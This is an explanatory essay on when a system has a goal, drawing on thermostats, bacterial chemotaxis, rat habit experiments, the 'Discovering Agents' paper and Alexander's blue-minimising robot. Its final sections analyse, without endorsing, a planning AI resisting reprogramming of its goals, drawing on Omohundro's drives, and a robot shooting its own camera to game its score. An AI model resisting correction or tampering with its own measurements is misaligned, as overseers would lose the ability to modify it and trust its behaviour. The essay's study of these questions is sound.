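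A simple thermostat shows how the interpretation works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, and leaves it unchanged at 20°C. If the room starts at 19°C with the heating on, the temperature goes 19, 20, 21, 20, 19 and so on, never leaving the good range of 19 to 21. While the switch is on, the temperature at the start of a step is always 19 or 20, so the observer interprets "on" as the belief that it is 19 or 20. Likewise, she interprets "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21.

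She can check that these beliefs change as they should. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20 and heated it for one step would expect 20 or 21. If the sensor reads 21, the switch goes off, and "off" includes 21. If it reads 20, the switch stays on, and "on" includes 20. A perfect reasoner would be certain of 20 after a reading of 20, but the thermostat's state still allows 19. The definition permits this because an agent may forget things as long as it never rules out the truth.

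The theorem has no exceptions, but this makes it much less informative. It applies even to a doorstop, which has one state and therefore one unchanging "belief", that everything is still within the good set. Virgo and colleagues call such models trivial and contrast them with a detective's knowledge of a case, which changes with every clue. They disagree with Conant and Ashby's view that a designer has to begin by building a model.

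They also stress that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent. In the thermostat example, the observer's description of the room includes the fact that heating adds one degree per step, and she uses this fact to check the beliefs she attributes to the thermostat, which itself has only a switch. If the same thermostat also worked in a greenhouse with very different physics, the theorem would let her attribute a model of the greenhouse to it as well. The patterns that make these interpretations possible are real, but nothing inside the thermostat could be used to predict the result of leaving the heating on at 21°C.

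### How bacteria find food

Critics of the thermostat example also argued that the credit for its success belongs to the designer, who did have a model. Kennaway replied that how a device came to exist is a separate question from how it works. A bacterium is a clearer example because it had no designer.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in fairly straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random new direction. When the concentration of a nutrient rises, the cell tumbles less often, so it swims for longer in directions that lead to food. If the concentration then stays at the higher level, the tumbling rate returns to its earlier value within a few minutes. Biologists call this adaptation, or perfect adaptation if the return is exact. Without it, a cell in rich surroundings could not respond to a further rise.

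The mechanism is very like the heater's. The cell's receptors send a signal that causes tumbling, and nutrients weaken this signal. Small chemical tags called methyl groups strengthen it again. One enzyme adds methyl groups to receptors at a steady rate *a*, and another removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *bA*, where *A* is the receptors' activity. In this simplified picture, the number of methyl groups, *m*, obeys

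*dm/dt* = *a* − *bA*.

The number of methyl groups stops changing only when *A* = *a*/*b*, whatever the nutrient level. This number corresponds to *u* in the heater, and *a*/*b* to the reference temperature.

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified this as integral feedback. Their analysis explained a surprising finding that Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler had shown in theory and experiment: adaptation stays precise even when the amounts of the cell's proteins change dramatically. In the equation, doubling *a* changes the resting activity, but the cell still returns to its new resting level after every change in nutrients.

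*Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests, however, that exactly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that coming close may be good enough for a cell. The internal model principle does not apply to a cell that only comes close, so one cannot infer from the theorem alone that it contains an integrator. The case for an integrator in *E. coli* rests on the known chemistry of its receptors.

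The loop holds steady the cell's tendency to tumble, not its supply of food. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* treats adaptation as a consequence of measuring how the concentration changes over time, which is more useful to the cell than adaptation itself. The methyl groups lag a little behind the nutrient level, so they provide a record of the recent past that the receptors compare with the present. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Dufour, Fu and colleagues, 2014) points out that integral feedback guarantees a return to rest only while the input stays constant, and a swimming cell keeps changing its own input. A cell that swims steadily into richer surroundings is like the heater on a morning of strengthening sun, and the same arithmetic predicts a lasting error. That error was a defect in the heater, but it helps the bacterium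 reach food by keeping tumbling rare for as long as conditions are improving.

This method has limits. If nutrient leaked through a wall, a cell would tend to stay close to the wall, even if it could reach the source by briefly swimming away. But *E. coli* moves towards food from many starting points, and in currents and concentrations that nobody listed in advance, without anything inside it that predicts where a run or a tumble will lead. Like the thermostat, it counts against Yudkowsky's "because".

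## What is the difference between having a goal and running a program?

Alexander argued that his robot has no goal because the short program it runs doesn't contain one. A control theorist who replied in the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* thought this argument proved far too much, like saying that the robot has no goal because it consists of atoms.

If brains follow physical laws, then something like a program also produces a woman's walk to a second shop for milk, though it is much longer than the robot's program and runs on nerve cells. If a complete account of the mechanism were enough to rule out a goal, people would not have goals either.

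The control theorist added that explaining a thing is different from explaining it away, which means showing that it doesn't exist. Rainbows still exist although optics explains them, whereas a good explanation of whatever people blamed on kobolds, the goblins of German folklore, includes no kobolds. He thought that goals, like rainbows, are real, and that control theory explains what they are.

### Where the two descriptions disagree

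Alexander accepted that a program can give a machine a goal. His example was Robot-1, which really aims to kill terrorists and would defend its program against a hacker. Robot-1's goal and its code lead to the same predictions about its behaviour, but this is not true of the blue-minimising robot. Someone who believes that it wants less blue in the world will expect it to shoot the hologram projector, while someone who has read its program will expect it to shoot the image. Alexander compared this to Newton's and Einstein's mechanics, which agree in most cases but differ in extreme ones, where at most one can be right.

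This answers the point about atoms well. Even a complete description of the woman's atoms would not predict that she walks past an open shop with milk in the window. Alexander objects to the robot's supposed goal because it predicts the wrong behaviour, and he uses the code only as evidence of what the robot will do.

But the reply only shows that the robot does not aim to reduce the number of blue objects, and someone can then propose another goal. To rule out every goal, Alexander also needs his overfitting argument, that any goal which fits every case ends up repeating the program.

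People with real goals also do the wrong thing in unusual surroundings. A thirsty traveller who walks towards a mirage still wants water, and he will turn round once someone convinces him it isn't real. Alexander ruled out ignorance as an explanation for the robot's behaviour by giving it an intellect that understands holograms, and it continues to fire at the image anyway.

Some readers doubted that this was a fair test. One wrote that if the robot's program replaced his own motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, he would conclude that he had lost control of his body, not that he had started to care about blue. Another compared the shooting to the kick of a leg when a doctor taps the knee. In their view, the robot is an intellect with goals, trapped in a machine it can't control. They may be right, but this supports Alexander's conclusion about the laser, because nothing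 the intellect learns affects where the laser points.

Odd behaviour in odd surroundings is weak evidence that a system lacks a goal. The evidence is much stronger if the behaviour continues after the system has received the information it needs to do better, and if that information can reach the part of the system that selects its actions.

### The designer's goal and the device's goal

Alexander assigned the goal in his story to the Department of Homeland Security, but the robot could have one too. To find out whether a device has its own goal, it helps to look at cases where the designer succeeds without the device's help.

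Suppose an engineer designs a bedroom air conditioner with a timer but no temperature sensor. She works out how much cooling an ordinary bedroom needs on an ordinary August night, and sets the machine to provide that much from ten in the evening until six in the morning. On most nights the room stays at a comfortable 22°C, but it gets too hot during a heatwave and too cold when a cold front arrives, because the machine does the same thing every night. Its success on ordinary nights is evidence that the engineer had a goal and knew about bedrooms, but not that the machine has a goal. A model with a sensor would cool harder in the heatwave without any further action by the engineer.

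The candle beside the thermostat was the reverse case, in which the device kept the temperature it sensed steady while the householder got a cold room. So a device's success in the conditions its designer planned for cannot show whose goal is at work. To find out, one has to change something after the designer has finished and see what responds.

The robot's usefulness to the department also depends heavily on the setting. One commenter imagined blue aliens that thrive on laser energy and would see the robot as an automatic baby feeder. The program gives no reason to prefer the department's view of the machine to the aliens'.

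Another commenter proposed using "goal" in two related senses. The designer and the robot work towards the same end, but only the designer intends it. This usage is reasonable, and people do talk about tools this way. But it would also give the air conditioner with the timer a goal, so it doesn't help distinguish one kind of device from another.

### A variable for what the system wants

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested looking at how an algorithm divides into parts. In *An algorithm with preferences*, he writes a system that has preferences as *alH*(*u*), where *u* is a special variable that tracks those preferences and *alH* is everything else. For example, a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets is part of *alH*, and the address his passenger gives him is *u*. If the address changes, he uses the same knowledge to take a different route to a different place.

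Armstrong's own example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a mathematical game in which a machine has to help a person whose values it doesn't know at the start. A parameter in the game fixes the person's values, and she knows it and acts on it, so her values are an objective fact about the game. Armstrong points out that an observer can work out her values more easily if he knows how she would act for each setting of the parameter. For example, if he knows that a driver takes the bridge to the airport and the tunnel to the stadium, he can tell where she is going when she takes the bridge. He couldn't tell from her route alone.

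A thermostat's dial sets a variable of this kind. If someone turns the dial from 20°C to 17°C, the same switch and heater will hold the sensor at 17°C. A chess program that searches through possible moves also has one. If a programmer reverses the scores it gives to winning and losing, the same search will find effective ways to lose.

It is hard to find a separate setting for the goal in the robot's program. The only obviously adjustable number is the threshold, and raising it just means that fewer things register as blue. A programmer could rewrite the code with a variable for the colour. Changing "blue" to "yellow" would then make the robot shoot yellow things, much as if its preference had changed. But she could just as easily make the response the variable, so that changing "fire" to "beep" would make the robot beep at blue things. Until someone changes a variable, both versions behave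 exactly like the original.

Armstrong calls this kind of rewriting an interpretation. It takes an algorithm that has no such variable and constructs one or more pairs of an algorithm and a preference, each of which reproduces the original, so that *alH* = *alH_i*(*u_i*) for every pair *i*. The robot's program doesn't determine which pair is the right one. The chess program leaves less room for choice, because its scores are a separate part that the search uses, and changing them changes the moves to suit the new aim. Changing the robot's colour variable alters only the target, and the robot would be as helpless against a yellow hologram as it was against a blue one.

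### Changing what a rat wants

Psychologists can't read a rat's program, but they can change what the rat wants, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They call this outcome devaluation.

An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food. Next she gives it the same food without requiring it to press, then injects it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After a few repetitions the rat avoids the food. She then lets it press the lever again, without delivering any food, and counts the presses.

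If the rat presses because it expects the food and wants it, it should now press less. If past rewards have just made pressing its response to the lever, it should press as before. The test has to leave out the food, because a rat that received pellets could taste them, dislike them and gradually stop pressing without having predicted anything. The rat has never pressed the lever and received food it dislikes, so to press less from the start it must combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. It is then predicting the effect of an action, so a rat that passes the test has a world model in the sense used here, though it may be a very small one.

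*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* gives a typical timetable. On each of three days, the rats received 40 free portions of the food and then an immediate injection of either lithium chloride or harmless salt water. The ten-minute test without food came a day after the last of these sessions. The next day, pressing earned food again for 15 minutes, to confirm that the poisoned group no longer liked it. Without this check, a rat that pressed as much as ever in the test might simply have still liked the food.

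Rats might also press less because they feel unwell or dislike the place where they eat. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson controlled for this in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their rats earned one food by pressing and received a different food free. The experimenters paired the earned food with illness in one group and the free food with illness in the other. The rats that had turned against the earned food pressed less in the test than the other group. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* describes a version in which each rat is its own control. The rats work for both pellets and vanilla-flavoured sugar water, and the experimenters pair only one of them with illness.

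Adams then varied the amount of training in his 1982 experiments, and found that devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. The heavily trained rats worked for a food they no longer wanted, so by Alexander's standard they had become behaviour-executors. In the terms used here they were pseudoconsequentialists, because they had formed the habit when pressing earned them food they wanted, and they no longer checked whether they still wanted it.

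Later experiments have found the same insensitivity. In *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior*, three groups of rats had long training with sweetened alcohol or sugar water. Within each group, some rats were then made ill after the drink and others at a different time. When pressing no longer produced anything, these two sets of rats did not differ significantly in how much they pressed in any group (*P* = 0.35, 0.85 and 0.66). A small experiment can easily miss a modest difference, so these results do not prove that the two sets behaved the same.

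*Stimulus control of habits* is more convincing on this point. Rats learned to press a different lever for each of two signals. In the test without food, rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed about as much as the others. Both groups strongly preferred the lever that matched the signal, so they were not pressing carelessly, and the test could detect a difference between levers. When the pellets returned, the rats that disliked them pressed less than the others, so they could change their behaviour, but apparently only after experiencing the results.

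Sensitivity to devaluation depends on more than the amount of training. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* compared five rats that worked for sugar water with five that worked for grain pellets. The food was devalued by letting the rats eat their fill of it. The two groups had pressed at similar rates in training, but only the sugar group became insensitive to devaluation. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, according to its full title, describes learning that starts out insensitive to devaluation, the opposite of the order that Adams found. So experimenters have to test each case rather than assume that a new behaviour is goal-directed and an old one is a habit.

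One of Alexander's readers argued that goals exist only in the mind of the observer. These rats are evidence against that as a general claim. Two rats can press the same lever at the same rate, and so look the same to an observer, yet respond differently when the food loses its value. The difference is in their nervous systems and not only in the description, and drugs can move a rat from one condition towards the other. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that earlier doses of amphetamine speed up habit formation, and that blocking one type of dopamine receptor reverses this effect while blocking another type strengthens it.

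### Habits in people

Researchers have found it hard to show in the laboratory that longer training makes people form habits, although one would expect people to form them at least as easily as rats. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), by Sanne de Wit, Merel Kindt and colleagues, reports five experiments in which longer training failed to induce habits. People who had practised more were no worse at dropping a response once its outcome had lost its value.

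This could mean that the training was too short, since a few laboratory sessions provide far less practice than years of driving the same way to work. It could also mean that people form habits but override them because they have time to think and know they are being tested. Robert Hardwick and colleagues found support for the second explanation in 2019. Volunteers practised pressing a particular key for each symbol on a screen, then had to learn new keys for some of the symbols. Those with long practice often pressed the old key when they had to answer very quickly, but pressed the right one when they had slightly more time.

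That experiment changed which response was correct rather than making an outcome less desirable, so it does not directly repeat the work with rats. But it suggests that the same person can have both a fixed response and a means of correcting it, and that which one controls the hand may depend on a fraction of a second. If so, it may be better to ask whether a person is executing a fixed behaviour in a particular action on a particular occasion than whether the person as a whole is a behaviour-executor.

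### Changing what an action does

Devaluation changes an outcome's value. One can also keep the value fixed and change which action produces the outcome. A commenter on Alexander's post had this idea in 2011, writing that the robot's decisions are not "controlled by the dependence of facts about the future on its decisions".

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turned a similar idea into a formal definition. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as any device could, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

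Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

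and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. It should therefore go right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, the two chances swap and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so bad that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four.

The test is fair only if the mouse knows about these changes, which it might learn by running the course many times under the new conditions. If the experimenter changes the ice once, without warning, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse's failure to adjust proves nothing, just as the traveller's walk towards the mirage proved nothing.

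Kenton and colleagues can also work out what the mouse wants. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice. If it still adjusts, it must care about its position for some other reason. The experimenter can also cut the link between the mouse's choice and its position, so that the choice achieves nothing. Moving the cheese should then make no difference to the choice. If it does, the mouse isn't choosing for the sake of the result.

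They prove that experiments like these correctly identify every decision in a system and the outcome it serves, but only under strong assumptions. For example, every agent must choose the best available policy whatever the experimenter changes, and must break ties consistently. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes. Under weaker conditions, the procedure will still find the real decisions, but it may also report some that aren't there. Real mice are not perfect optimisers, so the proof is best read as a precise account of what to look for.

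Kenton and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy than the devaluation test in one respect, because the mouse may adapt by trial and error, without predicting anything. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* ignored the loss of value when no food came but pressed less once they encountered the pellets again. A rat that learned in the same way that the lever's effect had changed could count as an agent under this definition. Adapting to changed effects therefore doesn't show that a system has a world model. Passing the devaluation test is evidence of prediction because the test rules out learning from new results.

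### Who does the adapting?

The robot fails both tests. Suppose the department makes peace with the people in blue uniforms and no longer wants them shot. The robot will fire as before, because its program cannot record that the outcome has lost its value. The heavily trained rats pressed less once they had encountered the unwanted food, but the robot will keep firing no matter how many people it hits.

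Another commenter suggested a blue goo that absorbs laser energy and uses it to grow, so every shot adds to the amount of blue. The robot keeps shooting, and because its program is fixed, it will never learn to stop.

An ordinary thermostat fails this test too, even though it passes Powers's test for a controlled variable. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it will cool a cold room. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that an existing thermostat is not an agent, but that a thermostat *together with the process that created it* is, because designers who knew about the cooler would have wired the switch the other way round. They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, while the finished policy generally isn't because it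 no longer changes.

By this reasoning, the robot and its department together also form an agent, because the engineers would presumably have chosen something other than a laser if they had known about the goo. This fits Alexander's claim that the goal belonged to the department, but it relies on what the department would have done rather than what it had in mind.

But including the creation process makes the definition very broad. The air conditioner with the timer counts as an agent if its engineer is included, and even the rock does if a plumber chose it for its size. In a LessWrong discussion, also called *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of an agent as a physical thing, and that a system combined with its creation process is a very strange one. Another critic asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that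 the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution as the thermostat does from its designers. The same author hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt by themselves rather than merely inheriting their agency. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

If the goo arrived tonight, the robot would behave differently tomorrow only if someone changed its code. If engineers are watching it through a camera and sending it new code, the robot and the engineers will adapt together, though only the engineers will work out what to change. If their department closed years ago, nothing will adapt, even if its staff would have designed the robot to handle the goo had they known about it.

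The critic's question about what counts as a policy also applies to devices that adapt by themselves. A thermostat could run its heater for ten minutes every morning, check whether the sensor reading has gone up, and reverse its switch if the reading has gone down. If the heater were replaced with a cooler, this thermostat would adapt without help. Whether its policy would have changed depends on the definition. If "switch on when cold" counts as a policy, the thermostat has changed it to "switch on when warm". But Zhu defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions, so the morning check was always part of the policy, which hasn't changed. On that definition, no running system ever changes its policy, and neither does a person, because the way she learns is part of the policy.

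Kenton and colleagues avoid this by dividing time into episodes. The policy is whatever the system does within one episode, and adaptation happens between episodes. An episode is one run across the ice for the mouse, and could be one day for the thermostat. The division may be hard to justify in other cases, since people can change their minds halfway through a task. But some division is necessary, because the control theorist was right that a goal-seeker may run a single program from beginning to end. Unlike the robot's program, the thermostat's includes a step that revises its response to cold according to what that response achieves.

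## What would make the robot a consequentialist, and what would it then do?

A thermostat that tests its heater every morning can detect a reversed switch only by letting the heater do the wrong thing for ten minutes, whereas a consequentialist can work out beforehand that the switch is reversed. According to Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, a consequentialist forecasts what would happen under each of its options, ranks the forecasts, and outputs the option with the best forecast.

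Suppose the blue-minimising robot worked like this and ranked outcomes with fewer blue patches higher. In the hologram room, one patch would remain if it fired at the image or drove on, and none would remain if it fired at the projector. It would therefore fire at the projector, even though the projector is grey. It could also reach this answer by working backward from the goal, which Arbital calls backward chaining. The image would vanish if the projector stopped working, the projector would stop working if something burned a hole in it, and the laser burns holes.

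### Success without foresight

Arbital calls systems "pseudoconsequentialist" if they behave as if they picked actions for their results but don't forecast anything. Natural selection is the main example. It is nearly true that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, but nothing had to predict that they would. Earlier spiders had more offspring because their webs fed them, and the offspring inherited the tendency to weave.

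Something similar can happen within one machine's working life. A program that learns the video game *Pong* from rewards may contain no model of what moving the paddle will do. It repeats the moves that won before, and these usually win again because the game stays the same.

The difference from real foresight appears when the surroundings change. Natural selection did not respond at once when people began to use birth control, and human DNA still reflects what led to offspring before then. If someone rewired the *Pong* controls so that "up" moved the paddle down, the program would lose until further training corrected it. A player who planned her moves and knew about the rewiring would press the other button from the first ball.

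Alexander's phrase "behaviour-executor" echoes the title of Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. In the essay's example, a liking for sugar and fat led people fifty thousand years ago to the scarcest foods they needed. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries, but ice cream still tastes good, and bread tastes fine even when it lacks the nutrients of leaves and nuts. The title comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whom LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes at more length. They argued that natural selection cannot tailor one organism's behaviour to one situation. The entry adds that if taste buds did aim at fitness, an overfed person might begin to find lettuce delicious.

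A chess computer also just executes instructions, but unlike a taste bud, it forecasts the results of moves as it does so.

Evolution has produced some systems that forecast and some that do not. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander describes how it first gave organisms fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, and later gave animals drives, such as hunger, which they had to work out how to satisfy. Evolution gave people hunger, but not the specific behaviour of opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. A hungry man who finds the fridge empty will think of going to the shop, so he is a consequentialist about food. He may still have no interest in having offspring, even though hunger was useful to his ancestors because it helped them reproduce.

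### Nesov's criterion

Yudkowsky's account describes what goes on inside a consequentialist. Vladimir Nesov, who also commented under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, started from the relation between a decision and its results. He was the reader who wrote that the robot's decisions do not depend on how the future depends on them. He had been working on ambient decision theory, a theory of rational choice, and the LessWrong Wiki page *Ambient decision theory* lists posts he wrote about it.

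Nesov writes *A* for the action, *O* for some fact about the future and *F* for the way *O* depends on *A*. The decision is consequentialist if *F* helps to explain *A*. For example, a driver can take a bridge to the airport or a tunnel to the stadium, and she takes the bridge. If the destinations were swapped and she knew it, she would take the tunnel, so the way her destination depends on her route helps to explain her choice. The bridge also has a toll. If she would have taken the bridge whichever route had the toll, then the way her spending depends on her route doesn't explain her choice, and saving money is not her goal. Explanation comes in degrees, so on this view some facts are better candidates for a system's goal than others.

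The criterion also rules out goals that merely restate the action. Being on the bridge cannot be the driver's goal, even though taking the bridge reliably leads to it. Nesov excludes this dependence as too simple to explain anything, because every action leads to itself and so it would "explain" any choice equally well. For the same reason, the robot's goal cannot be to shoot at whatever looks blue, which is the preference readers arrived at when they looked for one that fitted all its behaviour.

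Nesov planned two posts on the idea. He drafted the first, decided it was not much good, and went to improve his mathematics, so he left only a sketch in the thread. He noticed a similar comment by Yudkowsky and wondered whether they had had the same insight. Their accounts agree about Alexander's robot but differ once the robot has a model.

### Adding intelligence and a model

The obvious upgrade is intelligence, and Alexander imagines adding a side module with a human-level intellect, which understands holograms but cannot stop the laser from firing at one. The module learns about itself only by watching what the robot does, so it concludes that it is on a quest to rid the world of blue. Under the colour-inverting lens it notices that it is shooting yellow things, and Alexander imagines it horrified and ashamed, but the shooting continues. The module can forecast outcomes and rank them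 as well as any person, but its forecasts and rankings don't affect what the robot does.

Alexander thought people resembled this robot more than they would like. According to him, when a neurosurgeon stimulates the part of the brain that moves an arm, the patient often explains the movement by saying the arm itched. He compared conscious thoughts to the messages a program prints on the screen, such as "50% complete", which report on the work without doing any of it. In his view, hidden processes pick a sandwich shop because they have detected that its food is low in calories, and then produce the sentence "I should go there because it's low in calories".

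One reader found this account alien to his own experience. When he chose a place to eat, names and logos came to mind, his feelings about each one changed how strongly he favored it, and he ended up picturing himself in one of the shops. He thought in words only if the process got stuck. Both accounts may be partly right. People may choose by forecasting outcomes without words, and the reasons they give may still be poor evidence of how they chose. Unlike those forecasts, which affect what a person does, the thoughts in the robot's side module cannot affect the laser.

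Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, proposed an upgrade that does control the laser. His robot models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells. It always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the cell's colour, and its utility function scores blue cells negatively.

Assume that each blue cell scores −1. In the hologram room, the camera registers the image as one blue cell in the grid. The model predicts that shooting that cell will leave no blue, for a score of 0. It predicts that shooting the grey projector will leave the blue cell in place, for a score of −1, because nothing in the model connects one cell's colour with another's. The robot therefore fires at the image. The beam passes through, the next sweep finds the blue cell again, and the prediction stays the same because a failed shot does not change the prediction rule. With the lens on, a yellow ball appears in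 the grid as a blue cell, so the robot shoots it. The robot does nothing to stop the person who fits the lens, because the model represents that person only as a few more coloured cells.

So Wei Dai's robot behaves exactly like Alexander's, but it forecasts, ranks and chooses. It has a world model in the sense used here, because it can predict the effect of a shot that it does not take. Yet it does not steer, unlike the thermostat, which steers without a world model. An engineer who opened up the two robots could easily tell them apart, because Alexander's has neither a score nor a forecast. Wei Dai's robot would stop shooting blue cells if she changed the score of a blue cell from −1 to +1, or if she changed the forecast so that shots made blue cells multiply.

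On Nesov's view, Wei Dai's robot is a consequentialist about a world that really is a grid of coloured cells, but not about ours. He replied that one has to ask how the real future depends on the robot's actions and whether that dependence controls what it does, not what the robot believes about its shots. In an ordinary room the shots do remove blue things, but the robot would shoot just as readily at a blue goo that feeds on laser light. He added that an extremely rational version might spend its time in our world trying to influence the grid world, for example by signalling to grid-dwellers who were simulating ours.

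By Yudkowsky's list, which covers only the computation, the robot is a consequentialist with a very bad model. That description is better for the question here, because otherwise people would stop being consequentialists whenever they acted on a false belief. But Nesov's version helps explain why the bad model matters, since a forecast helps a system steer only if the forecast changes when the facts do.

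Wei Dai invented the robot for a different reason. He wanted to know what it "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of cells. Similarly, if a farmer sacrifices goats to please a rain god and then learns that the god doesn't exist, we can ask whether he wanted to please the god or wanted rain.

The farmer can think about this and give an answer. One reader argued that people in general, unlike the robot, can consider what they would want if their picture of the world turned out to be wrong, and can even choose to defer to a wiser version of themselves. Another reader was not convinced, and imagined a robot that makes a moving speech about deferring to its wiser self and then goes straight back to shooting blue things. Like the side module's shame, the speech would matter only if it could change where the laser points.

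A third reader thought the robot wants whatever minimises blue cells according to its current model. He expected that this goal would not translate into any coherent utility function over the real world, and that the robot would not agree to an upgrade that attempted the translation. The second prediction seems wrong, because the grid has no cell for the robot's own code. The robot would therefore forecast the same results with or without an upgrade, and would have no reason to refuse one.

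### What the score applies to

If the robot had an accurate model that covered lasers, holograms, lenses and its own camera, and it kept correcting that model with new observations, its behavior would depend on what its utility function scored.

Suppose the function scores the amount of blue in the camera's images from now on, and a lower score is better. Alexander predicted that such a robot would shoot its own camera and then sit still, and a small example bears this out. Three blue balls are in view, the robot can fire once per sweep, and each ball in each later image adds one point. If the robot shoots the balls, two are left in the next image, one in the image after that and none from then on, so the total is 3. If it shoots the camera, the total is 0. One reader suggested that if the laser couldn't point backwards, the robot would go and find a mirror to reflect the beam into the camera.

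The result depends on details that a designer might easily overlook. If the function counts only the next image and there is only one ball, then shooting the ball and shooting the camera both incur no penalty, and the robot may do either. The designer must also decide how to score a dead camera. If "no image" counts as the worst possible image, the robot will protect its camera and do something else, such as park in front of a white wall.

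In the hologram room, the robot could remove the image by shooting the projector, but it would do better to shoot its own camera, because that would also stop it from seeing anything blue beyond the door. With the inverting lens on, yellow objects register as blue, and the solution is the same. If a visitor brought an opaque cap instead of the lens, the robot would let them fit it.

Suppose instead that the utility function scores real blue objects, and again fewer is better. This robot also knows the world only through its camera, but when it considers an action, it uses its model to forecast where the balls will be and scores those balls rather than the forecast images. If it shot its camera, the model would forecast that the three balls were still in the room. The action would carry a penalty of 3 and achieve nothing. A reader of Alexander's post had warned that a robot like Wei Dai's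 might change its camera instead of the world if nothing in its utility function required the grid to match reality. Scoring the forecast objects is a way to meet that requirement, as long as the model stays accurate.

With the lens on, this robot needs evidence that its colours have been swapped. If the sky has turned yellow, it can infer the swap, and it will then shoot at things that look yellow, because those are the blue ones. It has no reason to attack the person who fits the lens, since it can correct for the lens without losing anything. An opaque cap would make it miss most of the blue objects on its route, so it would drive away from a visitor who carried one. The cap therefore distinguishes two robots that would behave alike in a room full of blue balls if their lasers could not reach their own cameras.

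In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Alexander says that a machine aiming at less blue ought to shoot the hologram projector. That is correct if the robot wants less blue light. But a hologram is not a blue object, so a robot that cares only about blue objects will ignore both the image and the projector and drive on. An observer who expected it to shoot the projector might conclude that it had no goal, when she had only guessed the goal slightly wrong.

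A model is therefore only part of what the robot needs to remove blue objects in altered surroundings. Its forecasts have to control the laser, observations have to correct them, and its score has to apply to the objects and not to the pictures. The robot also has to have suitable options and consider them. If it can only fire at whatever looks blue or drive on, even a perfect model won't lead it to shoot the projector. Finally, it has to look far enough ahead. Another reader suggested that a goal-driven system prepares its means before it needs them. A robot that forecasts only one step will never stop to charge its laser, because in the next step charging always looks worse than shooting.

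### Robot-1 and the hacker

Alexander's example of a machine with a real goal was Robot-1, a terrorist-killing robot that would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars. He thought this kind of stability was characteristic of goals.

Stephen Omohundro had already made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A system that plans will evaluate a proposed change to its goal by the goal it has now, as it evaluates everything else. Let *U* be its present utility function and *U*′ the one that the hacker wants to install. Whichever function the system ends up with, its later self will pick the action that scores highest on that function. Given the same options and beliefs, a later self with *U* must do at least as well by *U* as one with *U*′, and it will do better whenever the two functions rank different actions highest. Since the present system chooses by *U*, it has a reason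 to keep the hacker out.

Suppose the robot that ranks outcomes by how few real blue objects remain has 90 left on its route when the hacker arrives. If it lets him turn it into a car-maker, all 90 will remain. If it drives off, it has an 80% chance of escaping and finishing the job, so on average 0.2 × 90 = 18 will remain, and it therefore drives off. But if the hacker has brought a newer robot that will certainly clear the whole route, none will remain once he has finished, so the old robot does best to let him go ahead. On this argument, a planner protects its goal only when doing so serves the outcomes it already ranks highest, not for the goal's own sake.

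The assumption of "the same options" can also fail. Omohundro allowed that an agent can sometimes gain by changing its own goals, for instance because others will then take its threats seriously.

Besides a planner, the argument requires that the agent can forecast the relevant consequences. Arbital's example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about the number of paperclips. Anyone who infers that it would try to make itself more intelligent assumes that it can forecast the results of self-improvement, and that it forecasts more paperclips. Similarly, Robot-1 will defend itself only if it can forecast that a hacker at its control panel will install a new program, that the new program will change its actions, and that those actions will leave more terrorists alive.

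A chess program that searches many moves ahead is a good test, because Arbital counts it as a consequentialist. Suppose a programmer starts to swap its scores for winning and losing in the middle of a game. The program does nothing to stop this, although by Omohundro's reasoning it is the worst thing that could happen to the program, which will soon start looking for ways to lose. Its forecasts contain only board positions, none of which represents somebody editing the code, and it can only make chess moves. A deeper search would make it a better player but no more likely to protect its scores, since the extra positions would all be chess positions too.

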